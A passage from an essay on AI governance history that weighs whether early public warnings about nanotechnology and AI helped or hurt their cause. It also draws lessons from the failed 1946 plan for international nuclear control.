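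The early warnings might also have damaged their own cause, as many safety researchers later feared. After Joy publicized Drexler's gray goo scenario, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children. American nanotechnology funding went mostly to new materials and other conventional research, and Drexler lost much of his influence over a field he had made famous. But nobody built his self-replicating machines. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology as a possible but uninvestigated case of restraint. If fear helped steer money away from those machines, Joy got part of what he wanted, but they may simply have been too difficult to build.

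The case for speaking up was much stronger between 2015 and 2022, when safety researchers had funders and access to the leading companies, and frontier AI increasingly depended on specialized chips. They could have studied inspections and past treaties without blockading company offices. The response to the 2023 letter suggests that they had also overestimated the danger of being discredited. Two months after it appeared, the heads of three leading companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But ChatGPT had made the subject easier to take seriously, so the same letter might have been received less well in 2016.

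Even a rejected proposal can be useful later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies of the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear weapons. According to these studies, one lesson of the plan's failure is that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it preserves one country's lead. The studies also find that a powerful new technology can briefly make governments willing to consider radical agreements, and that failed plans expand the range of options people take seriously afterward. A halt to AI in 2005 or 2015 was probably unachievable whatever anyone had said, but inspection methods could have been developed and tested by 2026. The leaders who became interested in restraint that year had to begin without them.
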